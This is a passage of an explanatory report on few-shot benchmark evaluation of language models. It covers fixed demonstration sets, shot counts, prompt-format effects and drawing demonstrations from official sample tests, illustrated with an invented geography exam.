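# Fixed demonstrations and fixed test sets in few-shot evaluation of language models

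## What a few-shot score is and why its examples are fixed

Few-shot evaluation is a way of testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The evaluator puts a handful of solved examples, called demonstrations, before each test question, lets the model continue the text, and counts how often it answers correctly. The score depends partly on which demonstrations the evaluator shows and in what order, so the designers of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) often keep them the same for every question and every model. They usually fix the test questions too.

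Suppose that an examining body sets a school-leaving exam in geography. It publishes an official sample test, a practice paper of 40 questions with four options each, and an evaluator has gathered 600 more questions from past papers to use as the test set. (The exam, its questions and its numbers are all invented.) A prompt with two demonstrations could look like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about geography.

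Question: Which of these rivers flows into the Black Sea?
A. Rhine
B. Danube
C. Rhône
D. Elbe
Answer: B

Question: Which instrument measures air pressure?
A. Hygrometer
B. Anemometer
C. Thermometer
D. Barometer
Answer: D

Question: What does a contour line on a map connect?
A. Points of equal height
B. Points of equal rainfall
C. Towns of equal population
D. Places in the same time zone
Answer:
```

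The river and barometer questions come from the sample test, and the contour question comes from a past paper. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the solved questions make one of the four letters more likely to be the next token. The correct answer to the contour question is A. The evaluator then replaces the contour question with the next of the 600 questions and keeps everything above it the same. The model's score is the share of the 600 that it answers correctly.

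The model stays the same from one prompt to the next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, defines the few-shot setting as one in which the model gets a few demonstrations at the time of use and its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. The number of demonstrations in a prompt is the shot count, or k. The prompt above has k = 2, and a prompt with the contour question alone would be zero-shot. The two demonstrations form the demonstration set. The 40 sample questions are the demonstration pool. The evaluator may draw demonstrations from this pool, and none of its questions count towards the score.

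### What the score depends on

The evaluator has to settle seven things before there is a score at all.

| Component | In the invented geography exam |
|---|---|
| Model | Which model, and which version of it, continues the text |
| Demonstrations | The river and barometer questions rather than two others from the 40 |
| Order | River first, barometer second |
| Prompt format | The opening line, the word "Question:", the full stop after each letter |
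| Test questions | These 600 questions from past papers |
| Decoding | Whether the software always takes the most probable next token or draws one at random |
| Answer extraction | How the software turns the model's output into A, B, C or D |

Prompt format and answer extraction can affect a score more than the difference between two models does. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three evaluation harnesses, which are programs that build the prompts, run the model and compute the score. All three ran MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, with the same five demonstrations per subject. One harness compared the probabilities of the four answer letters and ignored every other token. Another checked the text the model would actually produce, so a model that rated the word "Zygote" above all four letters got no credit. The third compared the probabilities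 of whole answers, including both letter and wording. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether they included the word "Choices:". LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% and 63.7% on the two harnesses that scored by letter, and 48.8% on the one that compared whole answers. Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, in the same order. LLaMA-65B therefore led by more than six points on two harnesses and trailed by almost four on the third.

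Two scores can share a benchmark name and a number of demonstrations but come from different prompt formats. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. A public leaderboard gave Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B similar scores, 59.4% and 60.2%, while the makers of Llama 3 reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both used 25 demonstrations, but the leaderboard scored each answer option separately without showing the model the list of options, and the makers of Llama 3 showed the list.

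*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) describes few-shot results as sensitive to the choice of demonstrations, their order and the decoding procedure. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that changing the demonstration set produces a standard deviation of about two percentage points in the score, and that reordering the same set produces about as much.

### How the convention arose

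Brown and colleagues evaluated GPT-3 with per-question sampling: for each test question, they drew K examples at random from the task's training set instead of using a fixed prompt. K was typically between 10 and 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. Where a task had separate development and test sets, they tried a few values of K on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. Two tasks had no training set, so they drew those demonstrations from the development set. The original Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to, existed only as a single collection, so the team drew demonstrations from the same questions it was scoring.

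MMLU appeared a few months later, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 questions, which students collected from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The team set aside five questions per subject as a development set for demonstrations and 1,540 as a validation set for tuning, and kept about 14,000 for the test. They gave "consistent evaluation" as the reason for using "5 fixed few-shot examples for each subject". Each prompt had a line naming the subject, then at most five of these examples, then the test question and the word "Answer:". The model's answer was whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability.

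Gu and colleagues note that evaluators generally use that five-question prompt, and they credit it with making MMLU results more reproducible than results on many other tasks. The original sentence specifies which examples to use but not their order, and Hugging Face points out that the order can differ between harnesses that use the same five. A fully fixed design uses the same demonstrations in the same order for every test question and every model, with a separate set for each subject if an exam covers several.

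*RAFT*, a 2021 benchmark by Alex, Lifland and colleagues, fixes the pool of examples available for demonstrations but leaves the prompt open. It has 11 text-classification tasks that people actually needed done, such as spotting complaints on Twitter or screening papers for a literature review. Each task comes with 50 randomly chosen labelled examples, with no others for validation. In the team's experience with users of a classification tool, 50 was about the number people seemed willing to label by hand. For each test question, the team's GPT-3 baseline used the most similar examples from the pool, so two questions in the same task could get quite different demonstrations. RAFT is therefore a good precedent for limiting which examples an evaluator may use, but not for using a single fixed prompt.

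Later benchmarks mostly followed MMLU. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which presents Stanford University's HELM evaluation framework, explicitly departs from GPT-3's practice. It uses the same demonstrations for every question in a task, because someone who really had only a few examples would have to do the same. *TurkishMMLU* (2024) has a development set of 25 questions in each of nine high-school subjects and uses five questions per subject as demonstrations, each with a different correct letter. OLMES prescribes five hand-picked demonstrations for each of its ten tasks.

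### Reasons for fixing the demonstrations

Hendrycks and colleagues gave consistency as their reason for fixing the examples. Part of consistency is repeatability, meaning that the same materials and procedure give the same score again. Drawing examples at random can change the score, and a fixed set removes that source of variation. An evaluator could also make per-question sampling repeatable by publishing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, but checking the score would then require software that reproduces hundreds of draws exactly, rather than a copy of five printed questions.

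Fixed demonstrations also put all models under the same conditions. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, describe a comparison in which the conditions differed. Google compared its model Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, using an elaborate procedure for Gemini Ultra, in which the model reasons before it answers, and the ordinary five-shot prompt for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with the elaborate procedure and 83.7% with the ordinary prompt. GPT-4's reported score was 86.4%, so which model ranked higher depended on the procedure used for Gemini Ultra. The problem here was the method of answering rather than the choice of demonstrations, but the same objection applies to any part of the setup that differs between models.

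Researchers cannot always test models under identical conditions. Mai and Liang could not use quite the same prompt for every model because the interface to Claude 2 rejected prompts outside its own format, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to give only a letter. Even an identical prompt can suit one model better than another. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* acknowledges this about T0++, which its makers designed for zero-shot use but HELM tested with five demonstrations, like the other models.

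Supplying a fixed set of examples with the benchmark also prevents evaluators from picking a set that gives a high score. The 40 sample questions in the invented exam can form 658,008 different sets of five. If scores across those sets were normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, an evaluator who tried 20 sets and reported only the best score would on average end up about 3.7 points above the typical score.

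I think this is where the usual case for fixing is weakest, because it matters a great deal who fixed the set and when.

Fixing the examples prevents a favourable draw only if they were chosen before scoring or by someone with no stake in the scores. Otherwise, an evaluator can search for the best set and then fix it. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) samples examples separately for each question for this reason. Earlier baseline results came from a set that researchers had optimised and then reused for every query, and someone with little data could not count on finding such a set.

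Using one fixed demonstration set also reduces the work of evaluation. On the invented exam, one set means 600 prompts per model, and ten sets would mean 6,000. Demonstrations can also take work to prepare. For its step-by-step reasoning prompts, *TurkishMMLU* uses manually written solutions to five questions per subject, 45 in all. Sampling new demonstrations for each test question from all 225 development questions would have required five times as many solutions.

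Finally, a reserved set keeps the demonstrations separate from the scored questions. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) put the test question into the prompt as a solved example. Models copied the given answer, even when it was wrong. An evaluator who draws demonstrations from the test set, as Brown and colleagues did for Winograd, must at least make sure that no question appears in its own prompt, and near-duplicates are harder to catch. If the 40 sample questions are kept separate from the 600 past questions, the evaluator only has to check once that the two sets do not overlap.

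### Repeatability and robustness

A conclusion is robust if it still holds when the materials are replaced with other, equally reasonable ones. Fixing the demonstrations makes results repeatable but doesn't make conclusions more robust. Suppose that model X scores 71.0% on the invented exam and model Y 69.5%, both with the same five demonstrations. A second run may reproduce both scores exactly, but it doesn't show whether X would still lead if the demonstrations were five other questions from the same sample test.

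A little notation shows what the fixed design gives up. Let a(q, S) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly after demonstration set S, and 0 if it does not. With one fixed set S₀ the score is

(1/600) Σ a(q, S₀),

where the sum runs over the 600 questions. Per-question sampling draws a fresh set S_q for each question and gives

(1/600) Σ a(q, S_q).

If demonstrations are drawn separately for each question, the expected score is the average of the fixed-set scores over all the sets the evaluator might have drawn. An unlucky draw then affects only one question, rather than all 600 as it would with a fixed set. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* acknowledges that reusing one set makes scores vary more from one choice of demonstrations to another.

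The evidence suggests that changing the demonstrations affects rankings less than changing some other parts of the setup. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 models on MMLU and found that changes such as unusual answer symbols or a different scoring method could move a model by up to eight places. Replacing the demonstrations with trivial questions, or with questions from another subject, changed accuracy slightly and had little effect on the ranking. This is compatible with the two-point shifts that Li and colleagues measured, because a shift that affects all models alike leaves their order intact, and the 11 models were far apart, with zero-shot scores from about 42% to 73%. Models X and Y are only a point and a half apart, so a shift of typical size in one of them could reverse their order.

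A fixed prompt is not enough to make a score repeatable. *MUIAnno* (2026), a benchmark on understanding mobile app screens, uses fixed prompts and deterministic decoding, but warns that exact reproduction is difficult for models that run on a company's servers, because the company may update them at any time. Gu and colleagues add that the batch size and the type of graphics processor can change an answer when two options are nearly tied. Papers also define their terms differently. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "repeatability" for consistency when the identical prompt runs again, and "reproducibility" for consistency across reworded versions of a question, a meaning closer to what this report calls robustness.

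## Deciding whether to use demonstrations and how many

Before fixing a demonstration set, the evaluator has to decide whether the models need one, which depends mostly on their training. A base model has learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given the contour-line question without the solved river and barometer questions, it may produce a fifth option, another question or a paragraph about maps, since any of these could come next on a web page. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes prompts with three to eight or more examples as the usual method for base models. The standard number for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was eight.

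With an instruction-trained model, the evaluator can usually just state the task and the answer format. Lambert shows the MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, a 2024 model. The prompt contains no demonstrations, but it includes two instructions to finish with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter in parentheses.

Instructions do not always work, especially on small models. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories, using prompts that asked for only the category name and included zero, one, two, three, five or eight demonstrations. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both leaving articles out of the right category and putting them in the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 without demonstrations and 0.865 with one, and a second added only 0.002. One example can't teach a model much about sorting news,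 so Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model could already do the task and needed to see the format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly concludes that in mathematics, worked examples mainly align the output format of recent strong models and do not improve their reasoning, though weaker models may still benefit.

Demonstrations can also affect how a model interprets an ambiguous question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on a new base model, gives the example of a clumsily worded Russian question that was meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. A model in training answered with the number of eggs when it had no demonstrations, the breeding season when it had one, and the incubation time when it had two.

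### Where few-shot scores are still in use

Lambert says that testing generally moved to zero-shot in early 2025 and that demonstrations are now "very rare" for instruction-trained models. In summer 2024, the Tülu 3 team was still using a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot testing.

Reports on base models still use demonstrations. Yandex's November 2026 report uses five by default, but four for a test of cultural knowledge and one for programming tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares three base models in a table with a column for the number of shots. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts DeepSeek's instruction-trained models in separate tables.

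Even for base models, Yandex drops the demonstrations on its hardest mathematics and programming problems, because they can limit how long a model reasons. Without demonstrations, base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between attempts. On most of these tests, Yandex therefore gives each model 8 or 32 attempts and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base still scored close to zero, and Yandex left it out of the comparison. With demonstrations, it had scored 80.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, so its zero-shot score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

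### Gains and losses by question type

New exam benchmarks often report scores both with and without demonstrations. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) built Prot-Ex from Greek entrance exams for selective state schools and Pan-Ex from Greece's national university entrance exams. They tested four models with no demonstrations and with five. The closed questions were mostly multiple-choice or true/false. The structured questions required a word, a short phrase or a set of matched pairs. The open questions required a full answer, which another model graded. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from adding five demonstrations.

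| Model | Closed, Prot-Ex | Closed, Pan-Ex | Structured, Prot-Ex | Structured, Pan-Ex | Open, Prot-Ex | Open, Pan-Ex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KriKri-8B | +5.1 | +8.5 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.2 | +6.7 | +1.5 | −11.5 | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +1.5 | +6.2 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | +5.7 | +2.5 | −1.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The gains on closed questions are the firmest result because they were measured on 1,424 questions in Prot-Ex and 386 in Pan-Ex. The losses on structured questions are less certain because one benchmark had only 57 such questions and the other 41, although some losses were large. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 11.9% to 0.4% on Pan-Ex. Kyriazi and colleagues suggest that long prompts overwhelm small models, but acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from confusion about the format. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B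 answered a Greek question in English even though all five demonstrations were in Greek. The demonstrations were also synthetic, and real exam questions might have had a different effect.

Kyriazi and colleagues also kept some exams private to check whether models had seen the public questions in training. Their figures only partly support their claim that the private results closely mirror the public ones. On the five private structured questions in Prot-Ex, all four models improved with demonstrations. On both private sets of closed questions, however, Gemma and Qwen each answered one or two fewer questions correctly with demonstrations. These sets are too small to overturn the public results, but they are a reason not to expect every larger model to gain on multiple-choice questions.

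*DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, also found that the effect depends on the task. Three demonstrations helped most models with question answering and summarising, but made results notably worse in mathematics and science. The demonstrations gave answers without working, and the paper suggests that this led the models to skip reasoning they would otherwise have written out.

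### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, should be especially vulnerable to that effect. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported of its first reasoning model that "Few-shot prompting consistently degrades its performance". It advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples. The report lists this degradation as a limitation but gives no figures for it, and its results table still includes a 3-shot score for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

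Later results are mostly consistent with DeepSeek's. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in absurd versions of real-world situations, found that an updated R1 fell from a perfect score without demonstrations to between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules of the test. Ordinary chat models could lose more, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Demonstrations lowered every model's accuracy on both, and accuracy fell further as the number of demonstrations grew. These demonstrations included long worked solutions, so missing working cannot explain the drop.

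Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested smaller models trained on R1's output. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 10.0% with no demonstrations, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. These large gains may come from demonstrations making up for a poor zero-shot setup. The 10.0% is very low, given that R1 itself scored 79.8% on the same competition. Ge and colleagues always took the most probable next token, but Lambert notes that reasoning models need some random sampling to do their best. Most of the models also got a plain "Question:" and "Answer:" prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version, whose prompt had "User:" and "Assistant:" instead, started at 36.7% and dropped to 23.3% with five demonstrations.

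This may be partly because models copy the length of the solutions they see. Ge and colleagues found that many correct answers given after demonstrations had about 100 tokens of reasoning, which they attributed to imitation of the examples. Yandex found that longer worked solutions in the demonstrations generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. A short worked solution can help a model that would otherwise ramble or answer at once, but it can hinder one that already reasons well at length.

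### Choosing the shot count in advance

Each extra demonstration lengthens every prompt by about the same amount. Suppose that in the invented geography exam the opening line takes 15 tokens and each question or demonstration takes 60. The 600 prompts then total 45,000 tokens with no demonstrations, 225,000 with five and 333,000 with eight. If each demonstration also had a worked solution of 400 tokens, the total with five would be 1,425,000. Software that stores the processed opening of a prompt can avoid much of the repeated computation when the demonstrations are fixed, because every prompt then begins with the same text.

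A longer prompt can reduce accuracy as well as cost more. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing randomly chosen demonstrations with much longer ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer of the long ones, so that the total length matched the original prompt, brought accuracy back to about 68.1%.

A set should still be large enough to show every kind of answer. Dwivedi and Soni had four news categories, so their prompts with one, two or three demonstrations left out at least one category. Llama 3.3 70B did worst with two demonstrations, at 0.635, and recovered to 0.785 with five. The missing categories may have contributed, although Dwivedi and Soni suggest a different cause, that a few examples lead the model to deliberate instead of simply naming the category. In the geography exam, four demonstrations can show each letter from A to D once.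 Using five would match the MMLU convention and repeat one letter.

In the same experiment, going from five demonstrations to eight brought little or no benefit. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.006 and Gemini Flash Lite 0.013, both far less than the uncertainty from using only 200 articles. The three Llama models lost between 0.005 and 0.28. Each count used its own single set of examples, so these differences also include the effect of which examples were in the set. More demonstrations can also be arranged in more orders.

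The best number of demonstrations ranged from zero for two of the models to eight for GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator who uses the test scores to pick each model's best count will partly be picking lucky results. Brown and colleagues avoided this by tuning the count on separate development questions, but the geography exam's 40 sample questions are too few for that, since a single answer moves the score by 2.5 points. It is better to settle on four or five demonstrations before any scoring and keep to that number.

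### Why different shot counts need separate columns

Published scores have long used different numbers of demonstrations. Somani (2024), an unfinished research note, lists three for DROP, four for MATH and none for HumanEval, a programming test. It lists 11 for GSM8K, while Lambert lists eight. Using different counts for different benchmarks does no harm as long as every model gets the same count on a given benchmark. It is a problem when two models in the same column have different counts, as with two of Dwivedi and Soni's models.

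| Model | F1 with no demonstrations | F1 with eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.781 |

Llama leads GPT-4o-mini by six points without demonstrations but trails it by almost twelve with eight. If a leaderboard put GPT-4o-mini's 8-shot score (0.897) beside Llama's zero-shot score (0.907), readers would wrongly conclude that the models are about equal.

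Yandex's results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, show a similar problem. With one demonstration, Yandex's own model scored 50.5%, while Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Super both scored 50.4%. Without any, they scored 60.4%, 51.9% and 34.7% respectively. The zero-shot runs also sampled tokens at random, so the demonstration was not the only difference, but that is also a reason not to compare scores across the two settings.

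### A rule for deciding

If all the models being compared are base models, the evaluator should use demonstrations, with the same number for every model. If all of them are instruction-trained, the better default is zero-shot prompting with an explicit instruction about the answer format and with each developer's recommended sampling settings. This matters most for reasoning models. If the comparison includes both kinds, or small models that may not follow the format instruction, the evaluator should run every model twice, once without demonstrations and once with a number chosen in advance, and report the two results in separate columns.

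The sample test can show whether a zero-shot prompt works. In the geography exam, the evaluator would run each model on the 40 sample questions and read the raw replies. If a model often gives the right answer in a form that the software cannot score, the evaluator should first change the instruction or the software. If the problem persists, the evaluator should add the few-shot column before using the 600 test questions.

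Without this check, a zero-shot score can be too low, because correct answers in an unexpected format count as errors. A model that replies "points of equal height" to the contour-line question has answered correctly, but software looking for the letter A will mark it wrong. In Dwivedi and Soni's first analysis, the software found no category in 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's zero-shot replies. Better answer extraction recovered all of them and raised the model's F1 from 0.796 to 0.907. The original software did even worse with five demonstrations in the prompt, failing on 76% of the replies.

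## Taking the demonstrations from an official sample test

An official sample test is a convenient source for the evaluator's four or five demonstrations. The examining body wrote it, so its wording, number of answer options and layout should match the real exam. It normally comes with an answer key. Anyone who wants to check the score can obtain the same test, and the evaluator doesn't have to use any of the scored questions as demonstrations.

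Keeping demonstrations out of the test set matters more for short exams. Moving five of the 600 past geography questions into the prompt would barely shrink the test set. But *Thai Financial Domain Adaptation of THaLLE* (2024) tests models on three practice papers from the Stock Exchange of Thailand, with 50, 25 and 25 questions. Taking five demonstrations from one of the 25-question papers would remove a fifth of its questions.

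### Sample tests as test sets

Published benchmarks that use an official sample test in exactly this way are hard to find. Researchers more often score models on the sample test itself, sometimes because they can't get real exam questions. The CFA Institute, which sets exams for investment professionals, does not release past papers, so *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023) used mock exams. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) took its questions for the first two of the three exam levels from the institute's official practice pack. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) scored models on four sample exams bought from the IAPP, a body that certifies privacy professionals.

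*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did the same with two sets of official practice materials for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. For each test question, it drew five demonstrations at random from the rest of the same dataset. Every question was scored once and could also appear, with its answer, in the prompts for other questions. This method keeps a question out of its own prompt, but related questions can still appear together. On the second level of the CFA exam, for example, questions come in sets of four about a shared case, so a random draw could put a solved question in the prompt for another question about the same case.

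Taking demonstrations from the sample test therefore suits exams whose organisers also publish past papers. For other exams, the evaluator has to split the available questions between the demonstrations and the test set.

### Separate papers and reserved questions

The best-known example of such a division is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For most of its multiple-choice exams, OpenAI obtained two test papers, some from official past exams and others from commercial study guides. It developed its method on one, the "nonholdout", and reports running the other, the "holdout", once for the final score. The prompts contained solved questions in a similar format, with explanations. The prompt for an art history exam is laid out like an answer key, with each problem followed by an explanation that ends with the correct letter.

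The second paper is needed because an evaluator can keep the same five examples and still adjust the instructions, the sampling settings or the answer extraction until the score on the test paper goes up. Making all the adjustments on a different paper prevents this.

OpenAI also lists its exceptions. It had no second paper for a biology olympiad or a medical self-assessment programme, so it used the method it had developed on another biology exam. It reran two mathematics competitions after finding a bug that had cut responses short. After the evaluation, it discovered that its code had extracted answer letters in two different ways, but it believed the effect was minimal.

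For essays, OpenAI put one high-quality sample response from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, into the prompt to get writing of a suitable standard instead of an unnaturally terse reply. The response probably came from the GRE's publisher, ETS, because the report's references include an official ETS sample task. If so, the design is close to the one for the geography exam, except that OpenAI also used the same GRE essay for other exams, including history and literature.

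Many benchmarks come with questions reserved for demonstrations. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, takes its demonstrations from a validation split, and Gu and colleagues chose theirs from each task's training set. When a benchmark has no such split, a simple rule can set questions aside. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which tests compressed models in several languages, uses one demonstration per language, the lowest-numbered question outside the scored subset.

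An evaluator who needs to score every question can use two prompts with different demonstrations. The programming benchmark HumanEval has only a test set. *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) used the first four HumanEval problems as demonstrations for all the others, and the last four for the first four. No problem served as its own demonstration, but the demonstrations were not the same for every problem, and eight scored problems were used as demonstrations.

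In *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams*, Nunes, Primi and colleagues (2023) took three demonstrations from the 2022 ENEM, the exam that many Brazilian universities use for admission. They used a languages question that teachers had rated as difficult, and a human sciences question and a mathematics question rated as moderately difficult. The researchers scored models on 916 questions from 2009 to 2017, and for these questions the 2022 exam worked much like a separate sample test.

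However, they also scored models on the 2022 paper itself. When one of the three demonstrations came up as a test question, they removed it from the prompt and kept the other two. Three questions were therefore tested with two demonstrations instead of three, which a separate pool of demonstrations would have avoided. The effect on the total is small, since three of the 118 questions that needed no image can change the score by at most 2.5 points.

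### Demonstrations from a harder or easier exam

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, collected 204 multiple-choice questions with images from the local exam of the US National Chemistry Olympiad and 269 from the national exam. They took the demonstrations for local questions from the national exam, and vice versa.

For each shot count from one to five, they made five runs with different demonstrations, moving a window along the list of candidate questions. With two demonstrations, the first run used questions 0 and 1, the second used 1 and 2, and the fifth used 4 and 5. Publishing this rule makes the runs easy to repeat, but neighbouring runs overlap. If the window also moves one question at a time with five demonstrations, each run shares four with the next, and all five runs use only nine questions. Five unrelated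 sets would probably have given a wider spread of scores.

The table compares accuracy with and without demonstrations for the three models that they tested both ways.

| Model | Exam scored | Zero-shot | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Local | 30.9% | 37.5% with four |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | National | 30.5% | 32.6% at its peak, around four |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Local | 36.8% | 40.1% with five |
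| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | National | 39.0% | Slightly lower |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Local | 48.3% | Up to 50.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | National | 51.6% | Down to 49.9% |

All three models gained on the local exam, while only the smallest gained on the national exam. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because the local questions are easier and depend less on images. But each exam's demonstrations came from the other exam, so the harder national questions were paired with easier examples. Easy examples may help less with hard questions, and this design can't separate the two explanations.

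An official sample test can also be easier than the exam, or out of date. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* points out that the IAPP's sample exams are not identical to its certification exams, though the IAPP designed them to show candidates how they might perform. The IAPP also revises its exams as regulations change, so an old sample exam may no longer match the current syllabus.

A moderate difference in difficulty is probably tolerable, since Alzahrani and colleagues found that even trivial demonstrations changed accuracy only slightly. A missing question type is more worrying, because demonstrations often help mainly by showing the format. If the geography sample test has no questions with a table of rainfall figures, then no five demonstrations taken from it will show the model how to answer such a question.

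The evaluator can check for this by sorting both sets of questions by topic and type and comparing the proportions. *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* made sure that its mock exams covered topics in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, and the same check works for a demonstration pool. Comparing a model's accuracy on the two sets is less useful. If a model answers 70% of the 40 sample questions correctly, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a ten-point gap between the sample test and the past papers could easily be due to chance.

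### Answer keys, explanations and permissions

Some official exam questions are published without official answers. Kyriazi and colleagues had no solutions for some of the exam papers from Greece's selective schools. For the university entrance exams, they used solutions published by a federation of private tutors. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, includes the tax accountants' exam. Japan's National Tax Agency publishes the questions for that exam, but the answer key comes from a private company.

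An error in the answer key does more harm in a demonstration than in a test question. A wrong key for one of the 600 past questions lowers a model's score by at most one mark, but a wrong answer in a fixed demonstration appears in all 600 prompts. It is worth having someone who knows the subject solve the demonstration questions without looking at the key.

The answer key is enough if the models reply with only a letter. If the evaluator wants them to reason first, each demonstration also needs a worked explanation, which someone may have to write. Nunes and colleagues based theirs on high-school teachers' discussions of the questions. Each explanation identified the right option, justified it and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Commercial guides sometimes include explanations. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) extracted them from the answer key of a workbook for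 the American bar exam.

A model can also write the explanations. *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* used GPT-4 to explain the answers to five science questions from ARC. This is quick, but a model may give a bad argument for the correct answer. Its style might also suit models from the same developer better than models from other developers. A teacher should check such explanations, and whoever publishes the score should name the model that wrote them.

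An evaluator who can download a sample test may not be allowed to republish it. The tax agency's licence lets *JFinBench* distribute the questions from the accountants' exam, but the company that wrote the answers reserves all rights. The benchmark instead supplies a "recipe" that rebuilds those answers, and the whole of a bookkeeping exam, from the publishers' files. Cui and colleagues left out the text of their chemistry questions for copyright reasons and published only each question's year, number and answer, with a short summary. Evaluators who have a choice should prefer a sample test whose licence allows them to print the complete prompt.

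### Copied answers

A model sometimes repeats an answer from a demonstration instead of working out its own. Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) noticed this in preliminary tests for *CME-SpectrumBench*, a benchmark that asks models to analyse simulated data from physics experiments, usually after three solved examples. In one kind of question, the prompt gives three datasets with a particular energy for each (2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electronvolts) and asks for the same quantity in a fourth. Models sometimes repeated the example answers. The researchers therefore made sure that the correct test answers did not overlap with the example answers, so that copying could not raise a score.

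This precaution works for numerical answers but is impossible on an exam where every answer is one of four letters. Once the demonstrations include A, B, C and D, every correct answer in the test matches one of them. But if the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always copied the last demonstration's letter would get only a quarter of the questions right, the same as by guessing. Copying would lower the score of a model that knows some geography, and it could distort a comparison if one model did it more than another.

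A model's wrong answers can reveal whether it is copying the answer from the last demonstration. Suppose that this answer is D in the geography prompt. The evaluator collects the questions that the model got wrong and whose correct answer was not D. If errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, D would account for about a third of them. Some models favour a particular letter even without demonstrations, so the evaluator should compare the result with a zero-shot run. If D made up 60 of 100 such errors with demonstrations and 35 of 100 without them (both invented figures), the model would probably be copying.

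### Sample questions in the training data

Many models have probably seen public sample tests and other published exam material in training. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* warns that models may have trained on the past bar exam questions it uses, because these also appear in a training file distributed with MMLU. It keeps the questions from the commercial workbook private and reports results on them separately.

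Earlier exposure to a scored question can be a serious problem, because the model may remember the answer. Remembering a demonstration gives no direct advantage, because demonstrations aren't scored and the prompt already includes their answers.

Training on the sample test could affect a model's score indirectly, by helping it pick up the answer format from the demonstrations more readily. The demonstrations might also make the model more likely to recall other questions and answers from the same test. That would matter if the evaluator scored the model on the remaining questions, which is a good reason to leave the whole sample test out of the score.

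### Splitting the geography exam

Questions in the sample test may also appear in the scored past papers, because an examining body may build a sample test partly from old exam questions or reuse sample questions in later exams. Leaving the sample test out of the score does not remove these duplicates.

The geography exam has 40 × 600 = 24,000 pairs of questions to compare. Software can find exact copies after removing capitals, punctuation and option order. Reworded copies are harder. A common measure of similarity is the number of words that two questions share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. Suppose that the sample test asks "Which line marks zero degrees longitude?" and the past papers contain these two questions:

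| Past question | Shared words | Different words in total | Similarity |
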